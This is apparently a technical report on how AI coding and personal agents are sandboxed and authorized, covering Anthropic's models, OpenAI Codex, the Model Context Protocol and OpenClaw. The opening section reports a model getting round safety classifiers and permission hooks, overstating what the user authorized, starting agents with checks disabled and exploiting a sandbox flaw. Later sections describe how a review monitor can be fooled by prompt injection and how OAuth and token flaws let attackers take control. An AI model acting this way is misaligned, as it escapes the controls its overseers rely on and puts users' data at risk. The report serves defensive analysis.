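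Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents provides some evidence from real use, though it concerns the earlier Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, and in all of them Claude was trying to complete the user's task. Still, one coding request can involve hundreds of outputs, so even a rate this low will produce some incidents in a widely used product. The overstatements also show why auto mode's classifier doesn't receive Claude's own account of what the user wanted.

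In the same period, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. But it raised its overall rating of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after other incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Perhaps the best result for behavioral guidance in Siren came from a system prompt that described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report the problem if it lacked permission for something. According to Yang, this reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by 68–96%, to about 2% or less for the newest models. A developer can write such a description in a few minutes. In Cowork's original design, Claude had no indication that it was in a sandbox, so Anthropic may have been missing an easy improvement.

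The researchers also combined the description with auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, and unjustified use of outside resources fell to 0.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Anthropic says these measures don't replace configuring the sandbox properly and fixing its flaws. The measures also work best for a team that has already decided where the boundary is, because until then the system prompt has little to describe.

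## OpenAI Codex: a sandbox on macOS and Linux, and a later one on Windows

OpenAI's Codex allows a closer comparison than Claude Code and Cowork do, because OpenAI wanted the same limits for the same product on three operating systems. Codex launched with a sandbox on macOS and got one on Linux two weeks later. Windows had no sandbox for more than six months, and OpenAI then released an experimental version that it had to redesign.

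### What the first release enforced

OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex as an open-source tool on 16 April 2025, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent* (2025). In the launch-day README, OpenAI described three modes. In Suggest, the default, Codex could read the project's files but had to ask before changing a file or running a command. Auto Edit let it change files without asking. Full Auto also let it run commands without asking, and OpenAI promised that these commands would have no network access and could write only to the project folder and a few temporary locations.

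Only macOS had a built-in mechanism to keep this promise. Codex ran commands there under Seatbelt, the Apple sandbox that Claude Code later used too. In the talk *Safety and security for code-executing agents*, Matin (2025), an OpenAI engineer who worked on Codex, says that the team drew heavily on Chromium's Seatbelt rules. For Linux, OpenAI recommended running Codex in a Docker container and supplied a script to set one up. In a version of the README from a few days later, OpenAI wrote that on Linux "there is no sandboxing by default". Codex didn't run directly on Windows, so Windows users had to install WSL2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine.

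The system prompt described the model's workspace as sandboxed despite these differences. This led Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, to look for the sandbox on launch day, and he found only the macOS one. A Linux user who hadn't set up Docker therefore had no sandbox, even though the prompt described one.

OpenAI fixed this quickly. On 28 April it stopped Codex from running without a sandbox except in a container explicitly marked as safe, according to the change history in *codex-cli* (2025). On 1 May, Bolin added a sandbox based on Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts which files a program can use. The sandbox was active only in Auto Edit and Full Auto, so commands that a user approved in Suggest mode still ran with the user's full rights. Bolin also found that the sandbox failed when Codex ran in a Linux container on a Mac, and he made Codex stop with an error in that case.

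| System | At launch, April 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | No sandbox unless the user set up Docker | Landlock from May 2025, bubblewrap by 2026 |
| Windows | No native version, only Linux through WSL2 | Experimental sandbox from October 2025, then a redesign with separate user accounts |

### Broad reading, narrow writing, no network

With a sandbox in place, OpenAI could make a less intrusive mode the default. Codex can now read files almost anywhere on the computer, write in the workspace (the folder where the user started it) and run commands there without asking. Commands have no network access, and Codex has to request approval to use the network or write outside the workspace.

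Broad read access is convenient because a build may need compilers, libraries and settings from all over the disk. But it also lets a command read the user's credentials, as Claude Code's sandbox does, and the command could send them out if the user turns on network access. OpenAI's documentation page *Agent approvals & security* explains that commands then have unrestricted outbound access unless the user also enables a proxy with a list of approved domains.

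The `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders inside the workspace stay read-only. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but `.git` can contain hooks that Git runs later outside the sandbox, and `.codex` can contain Codex's own settings. The NVIDIA team's rule against letting an agent edit its own configuration would apply to `.codex`.

Codex recommends starting in read-only mode for a folder without version control, where the user could not easily undo a bad edit.

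### The choice facing Windows users in September 2025

By September 2025 developers could run Codex directly on Windows, but it had no sandbox there. Wiesen, who joined the Codex team that month, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or turn on Full Access, which let Codex run anything without approval or restrictions.

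The macOS default wasn't available on Windows at first because it depends on a sandbox for enforcement. Without one, Codex couldn't safely run even `npm test` unattended, because that command runs whatever the project's files specify.

Windows users had a third option, which Wiesen leaves out. They could run Codex through WSL2 and get the Linux sandbox. That suited people whose projects were already in Linux, but others had to install a second operating system and move their code into it, since working on Windows folders from WSL2 can be slow.

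In late October, the OpenAI engineer joshka-oai (2025) changed Codex so that when a Windows user asked for the normal mode, it switched the session to read-only and directed the user to WSL2 or Full Access. This was less misleading than accepting a setting that nothing enforced. But it also made the safe choice more restrictive, and Full Access removed the restrictions altogether.

### Why Windows' own tools didn't fit

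Wiesen's team considered three existing ways to isolate programs on Windows.

AppContainer is Windows' native sandbox for applications. It provides a strong boundary, but the developer has to know in advance what the application will need to access. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs a task calls for, so its developers can't know everything it will need.

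Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop, and Windows deletes everything in it when the session ends. It can run almost any program and would have been a stronger boundary. But developers want Codex to work on their own project with the tools they have installed, so OpenAI would have had to copy or connect the project and tools for each session. Windows Sandbox also isn't available on Windows Home. Anthropic accepted similar drawbacks for Cowork, whose users mostly need an agent to work on a folder of documents.

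The third option was integrity labels. Windows can label programs and files as low, medium or high integrity, and a low-integrity program can't write to a medium-integrity file even if the user could. OpenAI could have run Codex's commands at low integrity and relabeled the workspace as low integrity so that they could write to it. But every other low-integrity program on the computer could then have written to the developer's source code, including any that another application had confined because it was risky.

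### The first prototype

Wiesen's team then built its own sandbox from smaller parts. The team wanted the sandbox to work without administrator rights, which many people don't have on a work computer.

The team limited writes with an identity that belonged to no real person. Windows gives every user and group a security identifier, or SID, and each file has a list of the SIDs that may read or change it. During setup, Codex created a SID called `sandbox-write`, allowed it to write in the workspace, and denied it permission to write in the three protected folders.

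Codex then ran each command with a restricted security token, as Chrome does with its renderers. Codex's tokens were write-restricted, which means Windows allows a write only if both the real user and at least one SID on a short list attached to the token have permission to make it. The list contained `sandbox-write`, the current login session and the built-in Everyone group.

If a command tries to change `main.py` in the workspace, Windows allows it because both the user and `sandbox-write` may write there. If the command tries to change a file in the user's Documents folder, Windows normally blocks it because the user may write there but `sandbox-write` may not. Reading isn't affected, because the `sandbox-write` check applies only to writes.

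Because Everyone is on the list, the sandbox can't protect a folder that every user of the computer can change. OpenAI called this the biggest caveat when it asked for volunteers in *Help test experimental Windows sandbox*. Codex still warns users if it finds such folders.

The prototype's network limits were much weaker. OpenAI wanted to use Windows Firewall, but adding a firewall rule generally requires administrator rights. Instead, the team changed the settings that common tools read before they connect to the internet. It set the proxy to a dead address, configured Git to use a command that fails immediately, and placed fake versions of the remote-access programs `ssh` and `scp` where Windows would find them before the real ones.

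These measures stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls them advisory. A program can ignore the proxy settings and open a connection directly. Some legitimate programs do this because their developers wrote their own networking code, and an attacker's script could do it in a few lines. Although the limits were outside the model, they had the same weakness as an instruction because they worked only on programs that followed them.

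### Separate accounts, a firewall and an administrator

Wiesen's team decided it needed the firewall after all, but Windows Firewall can apply a rule to a user, a program, a port or an address, not to a SID on a token's extra list. The commands ran as the real user, so a rule for that user would have blocked the developer's browser too. A rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program on the computer, while a rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't have covered the programs Codex started. The only way to single out Codex's commands was to run them as a different user.

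The redesigned sandbox therefore creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline`. Creating accounts and firewall rules requires an administrator's approval at setup, which the team had originally wanted to avoid.

A sandboxed command now runs like this:

1. Codex, running as the real user, starts a small helper program under one of the two sandbox accounts.
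2. The helper creates a write-restricted token for that account, with the same kind of list as in the prototype.
3. The helper starts the command with that token.
4. Windows applies the double check to every write, and the firewall blocks the command's traffic if it is running under the offline account.

The helper exists because Windows wouldn't reliably let Codex start a program directly with a restricted token for another user.

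Using separate accounts also left the sandbox unable to read many of the developer's files, because one Windows user normally can't read another's personal folders. The prototype didn't have this problem. The setup program now has to give the sandbox accounts read access to the user's profile, the installed programs and other common locations. This can take a long time, so Codex does it in the background while the user starts work.

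OpenAI kept the prototype as a fallback because many companies block account creation and firewall changes on employees' computers. OpenAI's setup guide, *Windows*, says Codex may switch to this weaker version if it can't finish the full setup, and advises users to ask their IT department for help. So some company laptops probably have the weaker network limits, even though they may hold more valuable data than a hobbyist's computer.

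A user who replied to the call for testers found another gap. With a Codex feature called `unified_exec` turned on, Codex wrote a file outside the workspace. When Codex ran `whoami`, which prints the current account, it printed the user's own name instead of a sandbox account's. Turning off the feature restored the sandbox. This is one person's report about one version, but it illustrates a general problem with sandboxing individual commands. Developers have to route every new way of starting a command through the sandbox, and if they forget one, commands started that way run outside it.

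### How much of the trouble came from starting late

Most of the redesign's complexity would have been necessary in April 2025 too. Windows Firewall would have had the same limits then, and Codex would still have needed separate accounts. Wiesen says three of the prototype's four main drawbacks, such as slow setup on some projects, come with any custom Windows sandbox flexible enough for an agent.

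Codex also launched without a built-in sandbox on Linux, but Bolin added one in 15 days. OpenAI soon reorganized the code so that Linux used a separate helper program, much as macOS did (*Overhaul how we spawn commands under seccomp/landlock on Linux*). The Linux kernel already had features that could restrict a command and everything it started, while Windows had no ready-made equivalent that suited a coding agent.

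The missing building block doesn't explain the whole delay. *Windows Sandbox - Alpha version* (iceweasel-oai, 2025) added a first alpha version of the Windows sandbox on 30 October 2025, less than two months after Wiesen joined the team and six and a half months after Codex launched. OpenAI hasn't said when work on the sandbox began, but it probably could have had an experimental version sooner if it had prioritized Windows.

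Starting late on the Windows sandbox also caused problems. OpenAI built the switch to read-only mode and the instructions for installing WSL2. Three weeks later, iceweasel-oai's *Prompt to turn on windows sandbox when auto mode selected* (2025) replaced those instructions with an offer to turn on the new sandbox. Until the sandbox was available, people who wanted to use Codex directly on Windows had to accept constant prompts or no protection. Some who chose Full Access may have kept that setting afterward, but OpenAI hasn't published figures on this.

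The retrofit seems to have been much easier for outside developers than Firefox's was, since nobody had to rewrite Git or Python to run under a different account. But some users had trouble. One tester reported that the package manager conda crashed whenever Codex ran a command, and *Codex is useless, keeps asking to set up Agent sandbox* complained that after an update the Windows app did little except repeat its setup request. Changing an existing sandbox can also leave some users without support. When OpenAI moved its Linux sandbox from Landlock to bubblewrap, Codex stopped supporting WSL1, the older version of WSL.

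OpenAI avoided these problems in the cloud version of Codex because it controlled the computers. From its release in May 2025, the cloud version ran each task in its own container with no internet access, according to OpenAI (2025). In June, OpenAI let users turn on internet access and choose which domains and types of request to permit.

Releasing Codex on Windows before the sandbox was ready gave developers a useful tool sooner, and they could approve its commands themselves. Building the Windows sandbox later also let Wiesen's team copy the limits that already worked on macOS and Linux. But the WSL2 version had been available since launch, and OpenAI could have supported only that version until the native sandbox worked. This would have annoyed Windows developers who didn't want to use Linux.

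### Auto-review

Even with a well-built sandbox, Codex has to interrupt users to ask for approval when legitimate work requires access outside the sandbox, such as downloading a package or checking the status of a remote server. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how it works and how OpenAI tested it.

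Before Codex can run something outside the sandbox, the reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened transcript of the session. The transcript includes the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the model's hidden reasoning. The reviewer considers what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. It can approve a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorized it, but its policy forbids actions in the most dangerous category. If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

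Unlike the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, OpenAI's reviewer can use tool results to check, for example, whether Codex created the file it is trying to delete. But this means an attacker's text may reach the reviewer too. During testing, OpenAI's staff and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a system of this kind to ever provide guarantees.

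After a denial, Codex receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. If the reviewer keeps denying its requests, Codex stops. A user who disagrees can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may still refuse it, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

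- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
- 720 needed to leave the sandbox and went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the 7 denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. In the other 3 cases, it stopped and asked the user.

Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests, or about one for every 14 actions, compared with three under Auto-review. OpenAI says the snapshot is illustrative and that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox's settings.

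Like Anthropic's count of permission prompts, the snapshot measures convenience rather than safety. OpenAI also ran the reviewer on real requests that its employees had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. It therefore rarely blocks requests that employees would allow, but they may have approved some of those requests without much thought.

OpenAI tested safety on synthetic cases because its staff's sessions contain few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as sending data somewhere the user hadn't intended or weakening a security setting. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in a test covering attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included attempts to delete or tamper with data, the denial rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed some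 of these attempts mostly because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions.

The reviewer still let through about one overeager action in ten, too many for a company to rely on it alone. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases it used, so it's hard to judge how precise these percentages are. They also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's results for auto mode, because those came from a different set of actions.

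Auto-review checks only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, so it wouldn't check Codex deleting a day's unsaved changes inside the workspace. Codex could also add a malicious package to a project while working in the sandbox. Matin warns that such a package may later run somewhere with much more access, after the developer has merged the change. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model deliberately hiding its aims could do its damage inside the sandbox or write an innocent-looking request to leave it.

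Without a sandbox, the reviewer would have had to judge all 10,000 actions in the snapshot, with nearly 14 times as many model calls and many more chances to make a mistake. Adding Auto-review alone wouldn't have solved the problem for Windows users in September 2025, because Codex had no enforced boundary on Windows to separate routine commands from those that needed review.

### When strict limits backfire

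OpenAI built Auto-review partly because people were working around the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that some frustrated users switch to Full Access, where the computer enforces no limits and only the model's training restrains it, and that others approve requests they don't understand.

The most concrete evidence comes from the exceptions that OpenAI's own employees wrote. Codex lets users save rules for commands that may run outside the sandbox without approval. A "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command that began with `python`, which lets Codex do nearly anything by writing a script first. One employee's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

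Trębacz and colleagues had a reason to emphasize these problems, since they were introducing the remedy, and they don't say how many people use Full Access. But the rules record what people did, so they are better evidence than complaints. OpenAI's employees are presumably better informed about the risks than most users. Java developers reacted to a demanding permission system in much the same way, by granting `AllPermission` to everything.

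A late sandbox can make this worse, because by then users have found their own ways to avoid prompts. In *Codex CLI and IDE Prompting for Approval to Edit Files*, a forum thread from around September 2025, a Windows user asked for help because Codex still prompted for permission after they had set it to full access, turned off approvals and marked the whole development folder as trusted. Those settings would give Codex unrestricted access once the problem was fixed.

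An organization can forbid Full Access. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it allows its own staff only the read-only and workspace modes, and that users can't override this. It also tries to make these limits less disruptive. Employees' usual development folder is writable from the start, common harmless commands such as viewing a proposed code change can run outside the sandbox, and Auto-review handles most of the remaining requests. By the end of April 2026, Auto-review sessions accounted for most of the company's use of the Codex desktop app.

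Individual developers have no administrator to stop them from choosing Full Access, so Codex's sandbox protects them only as long as they are willing to leave it on. OpenAI therefore has a security reason as well as a commercial one to reduce unnecessary prompts.

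## The Model Context Protocol: authorization added after adoption

OpenAI could repair Codex's sandbox by releasing a new version of one program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard that many independent developers have built into their own software. Its maintainers can publish better rules, but those developers must update their software to follow them.

Anthropic released MCP, the standard behind Cowork's local connectors, in November 2024. Without it, connecting five agents to five services could take 25 pieces of software. With MCP, each service needs one server, a program that offers the service's functions as tools, and each agent needs one client, the part of the harness that communicates with servers. The client fetches a list of tools from the server, the harness puts their descriptions into the prompt, and the client sends any call the model requests to the server.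 Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the MCP software libraries a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated builds probably account for many of those, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol had no rules for checking who was calling a server. The maintainers added them four months later and have revised them three times since.

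### Local and remote servers

A local MCP server runs on the user's own computer. The harness starts it as a child process and exchanges messages with it directly, so nobody on the internet can reach it. The server also runs with the user's rights and can usually open the user's files, so a login between it and the harness would add very little protection, and a sandbox around the server would add more.

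A remote MCP server is a web service. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that popular hosting platforms give a new server a public address and don't require a login to use it. Unless the developer adds a check, anyone who finds the address can list the server's tools and call them.

### How an agent gets access to a calendar

Suppose a user asks an agent which afternoons are free next week, and the calendar is behind a remote MCP server. The user could paste in a password, but that would give the agent the whole account until the user changed it. MCP instead uses OAuth, an existing web standard that lets people grant a program limited access without sharing a password. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, break the process down roughly like this:

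1. The client asks the MCP server for the calendar. It has no credentials yet, so the server refuses and points it to an authorization server, the service that handles logins.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and supplies a callback address, where the result should go.
3. The client opens the user's browser. The user logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends a short-lived code to the callback address. The client exchanges the code for an access token, a string that represents permission to use the calendar.
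5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it before returning any events.

In step 4, the client must also present a secret it generated before the login began. This check, known as PKCE, stops a thief who has intercepted only the code.

If an outside company runs the MCP server, there is a second round of authorization, because that company needs its own token from the calendar provider. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers they tested in detail.

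A token is a structural control because a server that receives a read-only token can refuse to delete a meeting even if the model requests it. But the token limits only the kind of access. If it allows deletion and an attacker hides a prompt injection in a meeting invitation, the token gives the server no basis for refusing the resulting request.

### Five versions in less than two years

The original specification of November 2024 set no authentication requirements for remote servers, as Zhou and colleagues note. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes it as leaving the matter entirely to implementers. A calendar company could still require a key, but each client's developer would then have to support that company's method. It wasn't obvious which common method they should all adopt. In *Authentication*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page,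 one participant proposed decentralized identifiers, which users would create themselves and use across services, while another started a proposal based on OAuth.

In March 2025, the maintainers chose OAuth 2.1, which gave clients and servers one procedure to follow. They required clients to use PKCE and recommended dynamic client registration for step 2. Developers normally register a program by hand with each login provider, which is impractical when any client may meet any server. Dynamic registration lets the client register itself. Where a server didn't offer it, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification required client developers either to build in an ID for that server or to ask users to register the client and enter the details themselves.

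The next revision, in June 2025, addressed the danger of a token reaching the wrong server. For example, if the user had also connected a malicious weather service, that service could read the user's calendar if it obtained a token that works for the calendar. The maintainers therefore required clients to name the intended server when they request a token, and servers to reject tokens meant for other servers. Clients must send the name even to authorization servers that don't support the feature (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Presumably such an authorization server ignores the name and issues a token without that limit.

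The same revision classified MCP servers as protected resources, meaning services that check tokens issued by an authorization server. Each MCP server now publishes a small file that identifies its authorization server, which makes it easier for a company to keep using its existing login system.

Dynamic registration lets a program register under any name. The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 changelog introduces a recommended alternative, the Client ID Metadata Document. The program's client ID becomes a web address where its developer publishes the program's details, including its permitted callback addresses. To pose as a well-known coding tool, an attacker would then need control of that developer's website, although a fake program on the user's own computer may still be able to impersonate the tool.

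The November version also introduced step-by-step consent. An agent can start with permission to read the calendar and ask for permission to add events when the user first wants to add one. Under earlier versions, a client had good reason to request every permission at the start. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) lists another approval step in the same release, in which the user is asked for explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server.

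One MCP client may deal with many authorization servers, which makes it a good target for a mix-up attack, where a malicious authorization server gets the client to send it a code that an honest one issued. Under the July 2026 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), authorization servers should identify themselves in their replies, and clients must check that identity when it is there. Clients also must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. The maintainers deprecated dynamic registration but kept it available for authorization servers that don't yet support the newer documents.

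The July revision broke compatibility mostly for reasons unrelated to authorization. It removed the opening handshake and the sessions that tied a client to one copy of a server, so any copy can now answer any request. Descope, which sells login software, considers the authorization changes mostly additive. But the maintainers published all the changes as one revision, so a developer who wants to fully comply with the latest version also has to change how the software communicates.

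### Why a shared protocol is harder to change

In August 2026 Microsoft made its remote MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects, generally available. Three popular clients, Claude, ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor, couldn't connect to it because, according to InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026), Microsoft's identity system, Entra, supported neither dynamic registration nor Client ID Metadata Documents.

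A change to the rules has to reach several groups. Library maintainers usually have to implement it first. Developers of clients and servers then have to adopt the new library and release an update, which whoever runs each server has to install. Authorization servers often belong to yet another party. For the July revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers allowed ten weeks between the release candidate and the final text, and expected the leading official libraries to be ready by the end of that period. They could not set a similar schedule for everyone else.

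Old versions therefore stay in use. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one and told server developers to check which version their clients supported. The November version was only two months old, so some delay was normal. The protocol's original method of communicating over the network has lingered longer. The maintainers replaced it in March 2025, but it was still part of the specification in July 2026, when they formally scheduled it for removal.

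Under a policy adopted that month, the maintainers must wait at least a year between deprecating a feature and removing it. This is fair to developers, but it means they can't remove dynamic registration before July 2027. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers they surveyed advertised it. As long as an authorization server keeps it open for older clients, attackers can use it too, even if every new client identifies itself properly.

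Mozilla could block the old kind of browser add-on by releasing a version of Firefox that rejected it. Replit could choose a date and shut down its shared databases. MCP's maintainers can remove a feature from the specification, but a server that uses it will keep running.

Companies also have to be willing to adopt the new rules. In *Solo.io Says MCP Authorization Belongs to Enterprise Identity* (2026), Christian Posta and Louis Ryan of Solo.io call the June 2025 authorization specification a non-starter for large companies. They want companies' existing identity systems to handle authorization instead. The July 2026 revision partly addresses their objection. According to Descope, it is the first official version to include authorization managed by the user's employer.

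A company can avoid some of the wait by putting a gateway in front of all its MCP servers. The gateway rejects any call without a valid token, so the company can enforce one policy without updating each server. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency both recommend this central enforcement. The gateway does not help with servers outside the company's control.

### How many public servers check who is calling

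The most recent figures are for 30 November 2026 and come from AllMCPs, a directory of MCP servers. Aleinikov (2026) reports in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* that the directory sent 8,774 hosted servers a live request for their list of tools, without credentials, and 4,664 returned the full list.

Zhou and colleagues had published a similar survey in May, using a different method. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an MCP handshake and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. When two researchers checked 100 of those by hand, they found one that wasn't an MCP server.

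| Survey | Servers | Source of the sample | No authentication | OAuth | API key or fixed token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 | Internet search engines | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Aleinikov, November 2026 | 8,774 | AllMCPs directory | 53% | 34% | 6% |

The large difference in the use of keys probably reflects how the servers were found, so it is not good evidence that security got worse between May and November. People list a server in a directory because they want strangers to use it, while a search engine also finds servers whose owners never advertised them. Some servers may also show their tools to anyone and ask for a login only when somebody calls a tool, and the directory's test would count those servers as open.

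An open server isn't necessarily a mistake, either. *Authorization* (2025), part of the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 specification, still made authorization optional, and a server that searches public documentation may not need it. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan in July 2026 were gone three days later, which also suggests that many were short-lived experiments.

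But one server in the selection Zhou and colleagues examined gave anyone access to more than 5,000 of a company's customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company meant the server for internal use and left out authentication by mistake. We can't tell from the surveys how many others are like it.

Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers audited in July lacked OAuth. This figure isn't comparable with the "no authentication" column, because a server can lack OAuth and still be protected by an API key. An earlier scan by Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 servers through Shodan. The team checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to anyone. Compared with the 2026 surveys, this is some evidence that authentication has become more common, but the samples differ too much to measure the change.

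Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and confirmed at least one flaw in every one. By far the most common flaw was in dynamic registration. On 114 of the servers, anyone could anonymously register a client with any callback address. An attacker could register a callback address on their own machine and send the victim a login link. If the victim approved the request, the authorization code would go to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token. On 81 servers, the authorization server also let clients omit or weaken PKCE.

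These 119 servers aren't typical of all OAuth deployments. Each had to support dynamic registration and let an outsider complete a login, which excluded 316 servers behind strict company controls. The result still shows that developers often implemented enough of OAuth to make connections work but left out checks whose absence nobody would notice. Zhou and colleagues give the same explanation, and partly blame how quickly the specification changed.

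Adding authentication by default seems to help. Smithery, a commercial hosting platform, puts its own OAuth login in front of every server. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) compared 56 reachable servers on Smithery with 20 hosted elsewhere. On Smithery, 53 required authentication and the other three failed to connect. Elsewhere, 10 required it, seven were open and three failed. The sample is small and dates from June 2025, and the difference may partly reflect which developers choose Smithery. But Smithery's servers probably did better mainly because its login doesn't depend on each developer remembering to add one.

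### Would an earlier design have lasted?

Adding authorization to MCP after adoption can reasonably be defended. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* says that users at first downloaded servers and ran them locally. Descope's guide to MCP authorization agrees and adds that such a controlled environment did not need complex authorization. A common standard is also of little use until many people adopt it. Padilla attributes MCP's unusually fast spread to how easily a developer could turn an existing database or service into a server, while also documenting the harm that followed.

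The defense is stronger for local servers than for remote ones. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the maintainers replaced an earlier way of communicating over HTTP, the web's protocol, in March 2025, so the original version already supported network use. Anthropic could have set authorization rules for remote servers in November 2024 without applying them to local ones.

However, a complete authorization design from that date would probably not have lasted. The design that the maintainers published in March 2025 needed major changes within three months. They recommended dynamic registration in March, preferred another method by November, and deprecated dynamic registration the following July. Much of the difficulty came from letting any client connect to any server, since people had limited experience with that from ordinary OAuth deployments. The standard that MCP servers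 now use to identify their authorization server wasn't final until April 2025.

The maintainers could have included two of the later corrections in their first authorization design, because the relevant OAuth standards already existed. The standard for tying a token to its intended server dates from 2020, and the one for checking which authorization server replied dates from 2022. Much of the first design has lasted, including OAuth itself, PKCE and the rule that a client sends its token with every request.

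Anthropic could also have started with a much smaller safeguard, by making the official libraries refuse network requests without a credential unless the developer explicitly marked the server as public. That rule would have worked with a simple key, so it wouldn't have depended on getting OAuth right, and it might have prevented the exposure of the customer records. Some developers would have marked everything public to save time, much as Deno users type `-A`. Others would have relied on fixed keys, which often give every user the same access and are awkward to replace after a leak. But clients would have been built from the start to handle a refusal by supplying a credential. Today, adding a login to an open server cuts off every client that has been connecting without one.

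## OpenClaw: securing a personal agent after it had spread

OpenClaw, a personal agent that anyone can download and run, became popular without a planned release, unlike Anthropic's MCP. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began it in November 2025 as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. When he announced its final name at the end of January 2026, it had, in his words, "grown far beyond what I could maintain alone".

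A user gives OpenClaw instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. OpenClaw's harness, called the gateway, runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and stores the credentials for the accounts the user has connected. Depending on those connections, the agent can read and send email, manage a calendar, edit files, browse the web and run shell commands.

Willison (2026) dates OpenClaw's first commit to 25 November 2025. In late January the project gained 25,000 stars in one day on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, according to O'Reilly, a technical publisher. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reports that it had more than 85,000 stars and 11,500 forks (copies that other developers can modify) by 29 January. Willison counted 196,000 stars and 600 contributors on 15 February. Stars are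 bookmarks, so they are a better measure of interest than of installations.

### What protected a user in January 2026

Steinberger had considered security early in the project. Its guide, Clawdbot's *Security* (2025), dates from 3 December, eight days after the first commit. Clawdbot was one of OpenClaw's earlier names. On 6 January the project added a warning to the guide that the software was "both a product and an experiment" and that no setup was perfectly secure. On 15 January it added a command that checked an installation for common mistakes, such as a gateway that strangers could reach or files with loose permissions. Clawdbot could correct some of them automatically.

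Some structural controls were on by default. The gateway accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. On the main chat apps, Clawdbot treated direct messages as untrusted input and required unknown senders to pair with the agent first, so a stranger who found the user's phone number couldn't just start giving the agent orders. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) adds that OpenClaw asked the user before it ran dangerous commands.

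Running commands in a container was optional, and users had to judge for themselves which third-party skills to trust. In a checklist published around the time of the renaming, Auth0 told users to check whether their gateway was open to the network, how it filtered strangers, and which commands it ran without asking.

OpenClaw relied on the model to resist most prompt injection. Pairing controls who can talk to the agent, but the agent also reads emails and web pages written by people who have never paired with it. Steinberger advised using strong models and studying the project's security recommendations, because prompt injection was still unsolved across the industry.

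### The January flaw

The first serious test of these defaults was CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in the web page for controlling the gateway. The page could leak a user's access token to an attacker if the user opened a malicious link. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that gateways restricted to the local computer were vulnerable too, because the user's own browser made the connection.

With the token, an attacker could run commands on the victim's computer. OpenClaw's approval prompts and sandbox were outside the model, but they wouldn't have helped, because the same token also gave control of their settings. depthfirst's researcher didn't need a bug in the sandbox, since anyone with the token could turn off the prompts and move commands out of the container. NVIDIA's rule that only a person editing by hand may change an agent's configuration is meant to prevent this kind of problem.

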